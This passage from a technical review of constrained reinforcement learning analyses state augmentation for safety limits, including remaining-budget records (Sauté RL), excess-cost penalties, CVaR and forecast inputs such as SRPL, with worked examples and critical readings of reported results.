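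The forecast also can't be used on its own to choose between actions, because it depends only on the state and is the same for every action the agent might take next. *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026) tests how well predictors rank a robot's candidate plans by risk. The score is the probability that a predictor ranks a dangerous plan as riskier than a safe one, so 0.5 is chance. A predictor given only the state scored exactly 0.5, and adding the planned actions to its input raised the score to just 0.547 on one task and 0.527 on another. When a learned model of the environment first predicted where each plan would lead, the score was 0.791 on both. SRPL doesn't use its forecast to rank actions directly, so these results don't count against using the forecast as a policy input, but they do mean that the policy still has to learn from experience which action reduces the danger.

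A more detailed forecast could take over part of that work. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* describes a system that predicts separate probabilities of collision, getting stuck and outright failure for each candidate sequence of actions. *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (2026) computes a risk for each direction from how soon and how closely an obstacle will pass, and trains the drone's internal representation to predict that risk. This shows the policy where the danger is coming from, and so which way to turn. However, training requires the obstacles' true motion from the simulator, whereas SRPL needs only a record of when violations occurred.

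SRPL's labels also stop at the next violation, while the budget covers all the violations in an episode. An agent that will stay in a hazard for one step gets the same forecast as an agent that will stay for 50, if both enter after the same number of steps. The forecast depends only on the current state, so an agent that has used nine tenths of its budget gets the same forecast as an agent in the same state that has used none.

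## The case for recording past cost in the state

A forecast computed from the current situation leaves out past cost, so some researchers add a record of past cost to the state. They argue that no policy can make good use of certain safety limits if it receives only the current situation.

### Two robots at one junction

Suppose two delivery robots reach the same junction, each with a limit of 25 on its total cost for the episode. Because of random events earlier on the route, one has a total of 0 so far and the other has 20. A shortcut saves time but adds 10 to the total, and the rest of the route adds nothing. The first robot should take the shortcut and finish with 10, but the second should not, because it would finish with 30.

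A policy that receives only the robot's position and speed must treat both robots alike. It can keep every episode within the limit only by never taking the shortcut, which leaves some of the first robot's budget unused. The table compares four policies, assuming that half of all episodes reach the junction with each of the two totals.

| Policy at the junction | Possible totals | Mean cost | Episodes over 25 | CVaR of the worst half |
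| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always take the shortcut | 10, 30 | 20 | 50% | 30 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 15 | 25% | 25 |
| Take it only if the total is 0 | 10, 20 | 15 | 0% | 20 |
| Never take it | 0, 20 | 10 | 0% | 20 |

The second and third policies take the shortcut equally often and have the same mean cost. Memory therefore gives no advantage under a limit on expected cost, as Altman's result implies. Memory does help under a per-episode limit or a limit on CVaR, because the third policy saves as much time as the coin toss but has a lower CVaR and no episodes over 25.

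*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) also argues that under per-episode limits the best policy has to depend on the cost so far. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) cites a more general result. If an agent maximises the expected value of some function of its total return, a memoryless policy is enough only when that function is linear or exponential, which excludes functions that penalise only the cost above a budget.

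Moghimi and Ávila Pires also give an example in which the variation comes from the policy itself. At each step an agent can collect 1 point or stop, and its expected discounted total must not exceed 1. The best memoryless policy collects a point with probability $1/(1+\gamma)$ at each step, or 50.3% when $\gamma = 0.99$. It collects nothing in about half of its episodes and 2 points or more in about a quarter of them. An agent that remembers its total can collect exactly 1 point in every episode.

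### Remaining budget and Sauté RL

The simplest record is the fraction of the budget that remains. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add this variable, $z$, to the state. With a budget $d$ and a cost $c$ at the current step, it starts at 1 and changes by

$$z' = z - \frac{c}{d}.$$

The robots at the junction have $z = 1$ and $z = 0.2$. After the shortcut they would have 0.6 and −0.2. Costs are never negative, so an episode that has gone over budget stays over budget, and keeping the total within $d$ is the same as keeping $z \ge 0$ at every step. Sauté RL enforces this by changing the reward:

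$$\tilde r = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ -n & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $n$ is a large constant. The result is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with no separate constraint, so Sootla and colleagues could implement the method as a wrapper around the environment and leave the learning algorithm almost unchanged.

They prove that for any finite $n$ the best policy depends only on the state and $z$, and that the optimal values converge to those of the infinite-penalty problem as $n$ grows. If the infinite-penalty problem has a solution with finite value, that solution keeps the total within the budget with probability one. The condition matters because no policy can guarantee this if random events alone can exhaust the budget.

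The theory also allows discounted costs, with an update that divides by the discount factor at every step: $z' = (z - c/d)/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost from the first step weighs about 150 times as much in $z$ after 500 steps as it did at first. Sootla and colleagues set this discount to 1 in their experiments, and Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that an undiscounted record worked much better in their agent.

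Sootla and colleagues added $z$ and the penalty to three standard algorithms and tested them on a pendulum swing-up task with a budget of 30. All three stayed within the budget in every test episode, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods sometimes exceeded it. In Safety Gym, Sauté exceeded a budget of 20 in a few episodes, and its average return was lower than that of a Lagrangian agent. These comparisons favour Sauté by design. CPO and the Lagrangian agents had a limit on mean cost, and Sootla and colleagues set the budget to the average cost of an unconstrained agent, so the baselines could meet it with little change in how their costs varied between episodes.

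Their ablation is a better test of the record itself. They kept the penalty but removed $z$ from the policy's input. On a task that involves balancing a double pendulum, the agent incurred much less cost than the budget allowed and performed much worse. It seems to have left part of the budget unused because it could not tell how much remained. On the swing-up task, removing $z$ made little difference because every episode began from nearly the same position, so the agent had usually incurred about the same cost by any given point. Sootla and colleagues conclude that researchers who test on such a task could easily overlook the variable's benefit.

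Once $z$ is negative, the fixed penalty is the same $-n$ at every step, so an agent with a total cost of 26 has no incentive to avoid reaching 250. Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of over-budget episodes on the double pendulum, but values of 10,000 and above increased it, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

### Penalties that depend on the total

Jiang and colleagues keep the running total of cost in the state but make the penalty depend on it. An episode with total reward $R$ and total cost $D$ scores $R$ if the cost is within the limit ($D \le d$), and $R - \lambda D$ otherwise. A Lagrangian method subtracts $\lambda D$ from the reward of every episode, including those within the limit.

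*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, the published version by Jiang, Mai and colleagues, illustrates the difference with a small example. An agent chooses between three routes. Two each have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and the third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. The cost limit is 4, and the agent must take each route at least 10% of the time. Under the Lagrangian score, the third route scores highest when $3 - 3\lambda > 8 - 5\lambda$, which requires $\lambda > 2.5$. When only over-budget episodes incur the penalty, it scores highest when $3 > 8 - 5\lambda$, which requires only $\lambda > 1$. Both methods then arrive at the same policy, with a mean reward of 4. Sauté's hard limit would rule out the first two routes and leave a reward of 3.

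By changing $\lambda$, a designer can use the same method for different limits. An infinite penalty gives a strict per-episode limit, while a large enough finite one guarantees a limit on expected cost or on the probability of going over budget. The bound for the probability is easy to derive. Let $R^*$ be the best expected reward without any constraint, and $R_{\text{safe}}$ the best that a policy can earn without ever exceeding the budget. The optimal policy must score at least $R_{\text{safe}}$ after penalties, so its expected penalty is at most $R^* - R_{\text{safe}}$. Every over-budget episode has a penalty of at least $\lambda d$. Therefore

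$$\Pr(D > d) \le \frac{R^* - R_{\text{safe}}}{\lambda d}.$$

If the two rewards are 30 and 10 and the budget is 25, $\lambda = 8$ keeps the probability at or below 10%.

This penalty jumps when the cost exceeds the budget. With $\lambda = 1$ and a budget of 25, an episode with a total cost of 25 has no penalty, and one with a total cost of 26 loses 26 points. Moghimi and Ávila Pires point out that a critic has trouble learning this jump. Jiang and colleagues also analyse a smoother version, which penalises only the excess, $\lambda(D - d)$. They prove that an optimal policy for this version is also optimal under some limit on the expected excess, and that this limit tightens towards zero as $\lambda$ grows.

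Jiang and colleagues' agent earned the highest reward on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 among the methods that stayed within the cost limit of 15. CPO earned about as much reward but exceeded the limit. Jiang and colleagues' agent also had a cost critic that ruled out some actions, so the result does not isolate the effect of recording past cost.

### The record without the penalty

Moghimi and Ávila Pires come closer to isolating it. Their method, utility-constrained policies (UCP), gives the running total to both the policy and a distributional critic, and uses a multiplier to limit the expected excess over the budget. They compared several versions on CarGoal1 with a budget of 25, using five training runs and 1,000 test episodes for each.

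| Agent | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over 25 | Mean cost of those episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No record, limit on mean cost | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Record, limit on mean cost | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Record, limit on excess cost | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Record, limit on excess cost, training on many budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

Adding the record alone did not reduce the share of over-budget episodes. The junction example predicts this, because a limit on mean cost gives the agent no reason to use its memory to avoid high totals. The share fell sharply only when the training objective penalised excess cost.

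The table has no agent that was penalized for excess cost but lacked the record, so it can't show whether the penalty would have worked by itself. Sootla and colleagues' double-pendulum ablation suggests that the penalty alone would have reduced cost but made the agent wasteful. Even with the record, the third agent used only 2.9 of its budget of 25 on average, so some of its safety came from general caution. Training on many budgets gave a better return and used more of the budget, but more episodes exceeded it. It also lets a designer choose the budget after training by changing the record's starting value.

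### Why CVaR needs an added variable

CVaR also depends on excess cost, although the threshold is not fixed in advance. For a total cost $Z$ and the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes,

$$\text{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}[Z] = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ Z - \eta)\big]\Big\}.$$

For the robot that tosses a coin, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and the best threshold is $\eta = 20$. A quarter of its episodes exceed 20 by 10, so the formula gives $20 + 2 \times 2.5 = 25$, as in the first table. The next unit of cost raises the excess only if the episode has already reached the threshold, and the agent cannot tell from its present situation whether it has, so an ordinary Bellman equation cannot break this objective into steps. Researchers call the objective static CVaR because it applies once, to the episode's total cost.

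The classical solution (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) adds a variable that tracks the distance to the threshold. The only learning signal is then the excess at the end. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga et al., 2026) shows that this causes a worse problem than slow learning. In a task with no fixed end, the only bounded solution to the classical method's Bellman equation is a value of zero in every state. An algorithm that works with bounded values can therefore converge to this solution, which contains no information.

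Muni and colleagues charge for the excess as it grows. With a threshold of 20 and costs of 12, 6, 5 and 4, the running totals are 12, 18, 23 and 27. The older method gives one penalty of 7 at the end. The new one gives penalties of 0, 0, 3 and 4, which have the same sum. They work with returns, where the bad tail is the low one, and write the added variable's update and the new reward as

$$z' = \frac{z + r}{\gamma}, \qquad \tilde r = \max(0, -z) - \max(0, -(z + r)).$$

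Here a cost is a negative $r$, and $z$ starts at the threshold. The new Bellman equation provably has exactly one bounded solution, the correct one, and repeated updates provably converge to it from any bounded starting values. The agent learns values for a range of starting thresholds at once, and the designer then picks the threshold that gives the best CVaR for the chosen $\varepsilon$.

This is the excess penalty that Jiang and colleagues use, apart from the discounting. They fix the threshold at the budget, whereas CVaR optimization also searches for the best threshold.

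### Budget-conditioned reachability

Some methods track a budget even when the limit is on expected cost, although in that case the theory does not require the agent to remember past cost. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, track a budget so that their agent can learn about safety separately from reward. The agent learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded experience.

They first train a cost critic for the safest possible policy. It gives the lowest expected future cost, written $V^*_C(s)$ from state $s$ and $Q^*_C(s,a)$ after taking action $a$ in that state. With a remaining budget $\delta$, the agent may take only actions with $Q^*_C(s,a) \le \delta$. The states that have at least one such action form the safe set for that budget. This extends the reachability methods described earlier from a ban on any violation to a limit on total cost.

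Subtracting each cost from the budget works when the environment is deterministic, but not when it is random. Suppose the budget is 5 and an action costs nothing now, but leads with equal probability to a state with a lowest future cost of 0 or to one with a lowest future cost of 8. The expected future cost is 4, so the agent may take the action. In the second state it would still have a budget of 5 and no permitted action. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore use a different update:

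$$\delta' = V^*_C(s') + \frac{\delta - Q^*_C(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

Without discounting, the budget in the example becomes 1 in the lucky state and 9 in the unlucky one. The average is still 5, and the agent always has a permitted action. In general, since $Q^*_C(s,a)$ is the present cost plus $\gamma$ times the average of $V^*_C(s')$, the average of $\gamma\delta'$ equals $\delta - c$, so the present cost and the expected discounted next budget add up to the current budget.

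Brahmanage and Kumar prove that any policy restricted to permitted actions meets the limit on expected cost if the safest policy can. The rule may exclude some policies that would also meet the limit. It does not guarantee that each episode stays within the limit, because an unlucky agent receives a larger budget and may use it.

The method was tested on 38 offline tasks, with three random seeds and three cost limits. The table shows group averages for this method and for CAPS and LSPC, two earlier offline methods that also adapt to different cost limits. Costs are scaled so that a value above 1 exceeds the limit.

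| Group of tasks | Budget-conditioned: reward / cost | CAPS: reward / cost | LSPC: reward / cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety Gym (21 tasks) | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.34 / 1.10 |
| Bullet Gym (8 tasks) | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.60 / 1.01 |
| Driving (9 tasks) | 0.69 / 0.81 | 0.38 / 0.54 | 0.74 / 1.24 |

The new method stayed within the cost limit in every group. Its reward was only slightly higher than that of CAPS, except in driving. Its costs also varied a lot. On PointButton1, the average cost was 0.79 with a spread of 2.10, so some results were far above the limit.

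Brahmanage and Kumar also trained agents on recorded ship movements in the Singapore Strait. Their agent completed 88% of its voyages, compared with 73% for CAPS. Its rate of close-quarters encounters with other ships was 0.26, compared with 0.23 for CAPS and 0.30 for the human-steered ships in the data.

### The monitoring problem

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) makes a different argument for memory, based on a problem with three places. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and as much of the rest as possible at a base, $R_0$. From the base, it must move to one of the regions. Once in a region, it can stay there or return to the base.

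At best, the agent can spend a third of its time in each place. A memoryless policy achieves this by choosing each of the two available actions with probability one half at every step. With these probabilities, long-run arrivals and departures balance at every place when the three shares are equal.

A method with fixed weights cannot single out this policy. Suppose each step at the base is worth 1 point, each step in $R_1$ is worth $\lambda_1$, and each step in $R_2$ is worth $\lambda_2$. The requirements also subtract a constant from every step, which does not affect the choice of policy.

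| Weights | What maximises the score | Why it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both below 1 | Return to the base at every chance, which takes up half the time | The two regions share the other half but need two thirds |
| The larger above 1 | Stay forever in a region with the larger weight | The other region gets no time |
| One equal to 1, the other below 1 | Divide the time in any way between the base and the region with weight 1 | The other region gets no time |
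| Both equal to 1 | Any policy, since every step is worth 1 | The score cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones |

The robot with two routes had the same problem when a penalty of 0.2 made both routes equally good. Here, even a perfect search for the multipliers ends at $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$, where they don't help the agent choose what to do.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the multipliers to the state. During training, the agent learns what to do for every pair of weights, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. When it is later put to use, the multipliers continue to change. After each period of $T_0$ steps,

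$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\ \lambda_i - \eta\,(\text{share of the period spent in } R_i - \tfrac{1}{3})\Big).$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, a full period in $R_1$ lowers $\lambda_1$ by 0.33, and a period without a visit raises it by 0.17. If $\lambda_1$ is 1.1 and $\lambda_2$ is 0.9, the agent stays in $R_1$ for a period. The multipliers are then about 0.77 and 1.07, so it moves to $R_2$. The multipliers record how far each region has fallen behind. The sequence of policies meets the requirements, even though no single policy in it does. In a simulation with 1,000 periods of ten steps, the average share of time in $R_1$ was one third.

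Their theorem covers any number $m$ of requirements of this kind and makes three assumptions:

- Some policy exceeds every requirement by a fixed margin.
- The difference between each per-step reward and its required average is never larger than a constant $B$.
- The average over each period is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average.

Under these assumptions, the agent's long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one, and its expected average for the main objective is at most $\eta B^2/2$ below the optimum. A smaller step size $\eta$ narrows this gap but makes the agent react more slowly. The third assumption is the most doubtful, because a short period may start in an unrepresentative place. An appendix replaces it with a condition on the length of the periods.

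The coin-tossing policy meets the monitoring problem's requirements without memory, but a learning algorithm that uses a weighted sum of rewards may not find such a policy. Memory can make up for this. An alternative is to average all the policies from training, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that this is difficult with neural networks, because averaging their parameters does not average their behaviour. The guarantee also concerns long-run averages, so it is of little use to an agent with a budget for a single episode.

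### Long-run average costs

A 2026 result uses a record of past violations to speed up learning. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, study tasks that never end, where the limit applies to the average cost per step. A changing multiplier makes such tasks harder to analyse, because each change alters the reward that the agent is trying to maximise. They instead record the cumulative violation $z$ in the state and use the fixed reward

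$$\tilde r = r + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z').$$

$\Phi$ is a penalty that is zero while $z$ is negative, then curves upwards and finally becomes a straight line. Its slope acts as a multiplier that depends on the record, so further violations are penalised more heavily when $z$ is already high. The differences between successive values of $\Phi$ cancel when added up over time, leaving the total original reward minus the penalty for the final value of $z$. Because the slope has a maximum, the penalty at any single step stays bounded.

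They prove that, with high probability, both the reward lost during learning and the cumulative violation grow roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. Earlier computationally efficient algorithms for this general setting guaranteed only a $T^{2/3}$ rate. Ignoring constants, the two bounds are 1,000 and 10,000 after a million steps.

The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent can move between all states except those it eventually leaves for good. The agent must know the reward and cost functions and the margin by which some policy can satisfy the constraint. An optimal memoryless policy must also exist, so here again the record helps the agent learn, but the best policy does not need it. The algorithm is efficient only in the theoretical sense, since its running time grows as $T^{5/2}$, or $10^{15}$ for a million steps, before accounting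 for the number of states and actions.

### No warning before the first cost

The main weakness of a remaining budget is that it does not change until the agent incurs a cost. A car one step from its first collision has $z = 1$, just like a parked car. The rest of the state may show the danger, but $z$ adds no information about it.

The problem is worst when the budget covers one violation or less. In Mani and colleagues' driving task, the budget is one collision, so $z$ is 1 until the first collision, 0 after it and negative after the second. In their hand task, the limit is 0.1 and dropping the pen ends the episode. The drop would take $z$ from 1 to $1 - 1/0.1 = -9$, but $z$ is 1 at every step where the agent can still act, so the added input is a constant. Sauté RL then amounts to a penalty for dropping the pen. A steps-to-cost forecast is better suited to such tasks because it can change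 before the first violation.

Combining the recorded cost with a forecast of future cost partly solves the problem. The agent that Jiang and colleagues tested on PointGoal1 allows an action only if the cost so far plus the critic's predicted future cost stays within the limit. With a limit of 25, it would reject the shortcut for the robot that has already incurred a cost of 20 and allow it for the other. But the prediction is an average, so the robot at 20 could still take an action with a 1% chance of a cost of 100.

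## Does the added input carry new information or make learning easier?

A policy can take a remaining budget or a steps-to-cost forecast as input alongside the state, but only the budget can add information that the state lacks. SRPL computes its forecast from the state, so the forecast can help only by making a good policy easier to learn.

### Why a forecast computed from the state adds no information

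Let $f$ be the forecasting network, with its weights fixed.

1. A policy with the forecast chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s, f(s))$.
2. The state determines $f(s)$, so one can define a second policy, $\pi'(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s, f(s))$, which receives only the state and chooses every action with the same probability.
3. The two policies produce the same distribution over episodes. They therefore have the same return, expected cost, CVaR and chance of exceeding a budget.
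4. An agent with the forecast can also ignore it, so it can copy any policy that lacks one. Both agents choose from the same set of behaviours, and the best behaviour is the same for both.

Step 2 fails for the remaining budget. The two delivery robots reached the junction in the same position but with different totals, so a rule based only on position cannot copy a policy that treats them differently.

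These steps do not require the state to be Markov. The Markov property matters for forecasts that use the past, because if the state is Markov, even a forecast computed from the whole history adds no information beyond the state about how the environment will respond.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, provide a way to separate the two kinds of benefit. They study controllers that decide whether a language model should assist, ask for clarification or refuse, and they split a controller's excess loss into three parts:

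$$R_{\text{fitted}} - R_{\text{full}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{input}} - R_{\text{full}})}_{\text{information gap}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{family}} - R_{\text{input}})}_{\text{accessibility gap}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{fitted}} - R_{\text{family}})}_{\text{fitting gap}}$$

$R_{\text{full}}$ is the lowest average loss possible with full information, and $R_{\text{input}}$ is the lowest that any rule can achieve with the controller's actual input. $R_{\text{family}}$ is the lowest average loss among the rules the controller can represent, and $R_{\text{fitted}}$ is the loss of the rule it learned.

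Suppose that missing a usable shortcut at the junction counts as a loss of 0.2 and going over budget as a loss of 1. A robot that can observe its total can avoid both. Without the total, the best rule is never to take the shortcut, which loses 0.2 in half of the episodes, so the information gap is 0.1 on average. If a trained robot has an average loss of 0.25, the other two gaps account for 0.15. A forecast computed from position could remove at most that 0.15, and only the total could remove the remaining 0.1.

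Li and Shen's theorem assumes a fixed distribution of states, whereas a reinforcement learning agent's choices affect which states it visits. The decomposition is still useful vocabulary here, but the theorem does not show that it holds for CMDPs.

### Where the argument stops applying

Under partial observation, a forecast can add information if it uses something the policy doesn't receive. A network that processes the last ten camera images could predict danger from a pedestrian who has just walked out of view. SRPL's network couldn't, because it receives only the current observation. With camera images, however, SRPL appends the forecast to features that another network has extracted. If those features omit a distant hazard, a forecast computed from the original image could restore that information.

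The forecast might also help because a small policy network may be unable to represent $\pi'$, even though $\pi'$ always exists as a mathematical function. In most of Mani and colleagues' tasks, the policy network has two hidden layers of 64 units. The forecasting network has the same architecture, so feeding its output into the policy network gives the agent a deeper network overall.

The added input probably helps mainly because training is finite. In Island Navigation, the DQN's image of the whole grid already showed how far away the water was, yet the agent learned an optimal policy only when it also received that distance as a number.

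SRPL also retains experience that some algorithms discard. CPO updates its policy from the latest batch of episodes, while SRPL's forecasting network also trains on stored older episodes. The forecast can therefore give the policy information about the environment from those older episodes, even though it adds no facts about the current state. This reuse can't fully explain the faster learning, because Mani and colleagues also found faster learning when they added SRPL to Conservative Safety Critics and CVPO, which already reuse old experience.

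### Redundant inputs in other agents

Results from ordinary reinforcement learning show that redundant inputs can speed up learning. Ota, Oiki and colleagues (2020), in *Can Increasing Input Dimensionality Improve Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a network to predict the next observation and gave its internal features to the agent. Each layer passes on its own input next to the new features it computes:

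$$y = [x,\ \sigma(W x)]$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $W$ is a matrix of learned weights and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The final output therefore still contains the original observation, and the rest of it adds no information beyond that observation. Ota and colleagues found that agents still learned faster from the longer input, with several algorithms whose settings had not been retuned. They attribute this partly to larger networks, which can represent more complex functions.

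An agent can also benefit without extra input when it acts. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learns a model of its environment during training solely to improve the features its cost critic uses. Without this extra training, its average return on a navigation task fell from 0.898 to 0.770, and its average cost rose from 0.920 to 1.747.

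More input does not always help, however. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot inside a learned simulation, where a network estimates reward and cost from the simulated state and the robot's proposed actions. Adding predicted future states to that network's input gave only marginal safety gains and made the results less stable. The test covered one task, and the predictions went to the estimator instead of the policy. Still, the result illustrates how an added input can make the minimum achievable loss harder to reach, even though it can't raise that minimum.

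### What SRPL's ablation separates

Mani and colleagues compared three versions of the safety input. The first, v1, was a scalar, the probability of a violation under the current policy. The second, v2, was a distribution over steps to the next violation, learned from the current policy's episodes. The third, v3, was SRPL, which learns the same kind of distribution from both current and past policies' episodes.

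| Form of the input | Current policy's data | Past policies' data as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar | v1: no gain over CPO | Not tested |
| Distribution | v2: some gain | v3: largest gain |

Comparing v2 and v3 shows that older data helped when the input was a distribution. Mani and colleagues suggest two reasons. Past policies visited a wider range of states, and a forecast based on many policies changes less with each policy update, so the policy's input is more stable. The ablation can't distinguish between these reasons.

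A distribution appears to work better than a scalar in the comparison between v1 and v2, but the two versions may differ in other ways too. Mani and colleagues cite Bharadhwaj's safety critic as the model for v1. That critic learns from its own predictions through a Bellman equation, whereas SRPL's network learns from observed step counts. If v1 followed that design, the gain could come from the training method. The two versions may also predict over different time horizons.

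They attribute v1's failure to redundancy, since CPO's cost critic already captures the same information. This can't be the whole explanation, because CPO's policy does not receive the critic's output, and the state already determines the outputs of v2 and v3 as well. More plausibly, CPO already learns how much cost to expect but has trouble learning when it will occur. If v1's predictor was about as large as the others, v1's failure is also evidence against the explanation that any extra network would help.

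The ablation doesn't include a scalar learned from past policies' data. One could compute such a scalar from SRPL's existing forecast as 1 minus the probability in the last bin, which is the probability of a violation within roughly the forecast's horizon. If this scalar worked as well as the full vector, the benefit would come from the data rather than the distribution. Without this test, the ablation doesn't establish Mani and colleagues' claim that a scalar is too simple.

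### The sensor comparison

If the forecast makes learning easier, it should help more when the policy's input is harder to interpret. Mani and colleagues tested this on PointGoal1 with three sensors: LiDAR (which measures distances to nearby objects), a depth camera and a colour (RGB) camera. The table shows their cost rates converted to cost per 1,000 training steps.

| Sensor | Return: CPO | Return: CPO with SRPL | Cost: CPO | Cost: CPO with SRPL |
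| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiDAR | 6.45 ± 2.91 | 11.63 ± 2.28 | 16.1 ± 1.2 | 14.9 ± 0.3 |
| Depth | 3.78 ± 2.41 | 9.44 ± 3.86 | 19.1 ± 4.8 | 16.6 ± 1.0 |
| RGB | 2.54 ± 1.84 | 8.13 ± 4.46 | 20.0 ± 3.3 | 17.0 ± 3.7 |

In Mani and colleagues' experiments, the forecast increases return by nearly equal amounts with LiDAR (5.2), depth (5.7) and RGB (5.6). The percentage gain grows from 80% with LiDAR to 150% with depth and 220% with RGB because CPO's own return falls. Mani and colleagues conclude that the forecast becomes more important as the observations become more complex, but the absolute gains don't show this.

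The costs fell by 7%, 13% and 15%. The paper reports reductions of 20%, 27% and 30%, which do not match its own cost rates. The absolute reductions grow from 1.2 to 2.5 and then 3.0, but with five seeds the last two would have standard errors of about 2.2, so the growth could be noise.

The results support a benefit with all three sensors, but not a clear trend. Changing the sensor also changes how much of the scene the agent observes, since a forward-facing camera misses hazards behind the robot. SRPL's forecast can't recover those hazards because it uses the same image as the policy. Its gains with cameras are therefore still more likely to come from easier learning than from new information.

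### Features that reward and cost can share

An agent can learn one set of features for predicting both reward and cost, instead of adding a forecast to the state. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* argues that separate critics duplicate work, because each has to learn how the environment behaves. Its method, SafeDSR, uses one network to predict the discounted sum of future features. It multiplies this prediction by one set of weights to estimate reward and by another to estimate cost. If the hazards move, the agent can relearn the cost weights without retraining the whole network. In a simple grid world, SafeDSR adapted to new costs within a few interactions.

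Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, provide theory for shared features. A CMDP is low-rank if a short list of $d$ features captures everything about a state and action that affects the next state:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a),\ \mu(s') \rangle$$

The angle brackets mean that one multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. Substituting this into the Bellman equation for cost gives

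$$Q_C(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\,\langle \phi(s,a),\ w_C \rangle, \qquad w_C = \int \mu(s')\,V_C(s')\,ds'.$$

The reward critic has the same form and the same $\phi$, with its own weights $w_R$.

Suppose each action leads to either clear ground or ice, and $\phi$ lists the two probabilities. Clear ground has an expected future reward of 10 and no future cost, while ice has a reward of 6 and a cost of 5. An action with $\phi = (0.9, 0.1)$ has an expected future reward of 9.6 and a cost of 0.5. For $\phi = (0.5, 0.5)$, the figures are 8 and 2.5. An agent given $\phi$ has to learn only two weights for reward and two for cost, however many individual states there are.

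Zhou and colleagues' algorithm learns the features from sampled transitions. It gives the agent a bonus for trying actions whose features it has rarely encountered and uses a multiplier to enforce the constraint. Zhou and colleagues measure the total reward lost and the total constraint violation over $K$ rounds of learning, and allow good rounds to offset bad ones.

The bounds depend on whether they count the agent's exploratory actions. If the agent explores with probability $k^{-p}$ in round $k$, the policies it learns have bounds of order $K^{1/2+p}$ over $K$ rounds. The exploratory actions add a term of order $K^{1-p}$. With $p = 0$, the learned policies reach $\sqrt{K}$, the rate that earlier algorithms reached with known features. The best overall rate is $K^{3/4}$, at $p = 1/4$, where the two exponents are equal. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the bound is 100 for the learned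 policies at $p = 0$ and 1,000 overall at $p = 1/4$.

These bounds depend on the number of features and actions, whereas bounds for methods that treat every state separately grow with the number of states. The theory shows how good features can reduce the experience an agent needs without changing which policies are possible. It assumes that the environment is low-rank, that a finite set of candidate models contains the true one, and that the algorithm can fit and plan exactly. The bounds also omit some of the steps the agent takes to collect its samples.

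For Safety Gym, Zhou and colleagues replaced the exact procedure with neural networks. They compared two agents, one whose reward and cost critics use the learned features and one that receives the raw state and action. The table gives final results after a million steps, over three seeds. In the two push tasks, the robot has to move a box to a goal.

| Task | Raw input: return | Raw input: cost | Learned features: return | Learned features: cost |
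| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 | −1.38 ± 0.58 | 27.85 ± 18.99 | −0.14 ± 0.03 | 16.45 ± 12.69 |
| PointPush1 | −1.40 ± 0.60 | 32.17 ± 14.66 | −0.17 ± 0.12 | 12.13 ± 6.95 |
| PointPush2 | −1.40 ± 0.71 | 13.00 ± 8.17 | −0.03 ± 0.01 | 10.90 ± 3.85 |

Learned features improved both averages on every task, but neither agent learned to do the tasks. The reward measures progress towards the goal, so a robot that stood still would have a return of about zero. The agents with learned features may have reduced their costs partly by moving less. Zhou and colleagues say they report only completed, positive results, so the table may overstate how often the method helps.

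*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) proves a $K^{3/4}$ bound for a method that learns features without modelling the transitions. In the paper's experiment, an agent has to find a sequence of six correct actions from noisy images while keeping its expected cost below 1. The new method came close to the maximum reward of 1 and stayed within the limit, while CPO earned almost nothing. Two older methods that also learn features did less well. HOMER met the limit with a reward of about 0.8, and BRIEE earned about 0.4 and exceeded the limit, so learning features was not enough on its own to match the new method. With a sequence of 12 actions, the new method earned only 0.021. The proof does not cover the neural version used in these experiments.

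### An experiment that would decide the question

In ordinary reinforcement learning, *For SALE* (2023) removes learned features from the policy's input while the value function keeps them, and then does the reverse. The same approach would suit SRPL, because SRPL appends its forecast to the state, so the critics may receive the forecast too.

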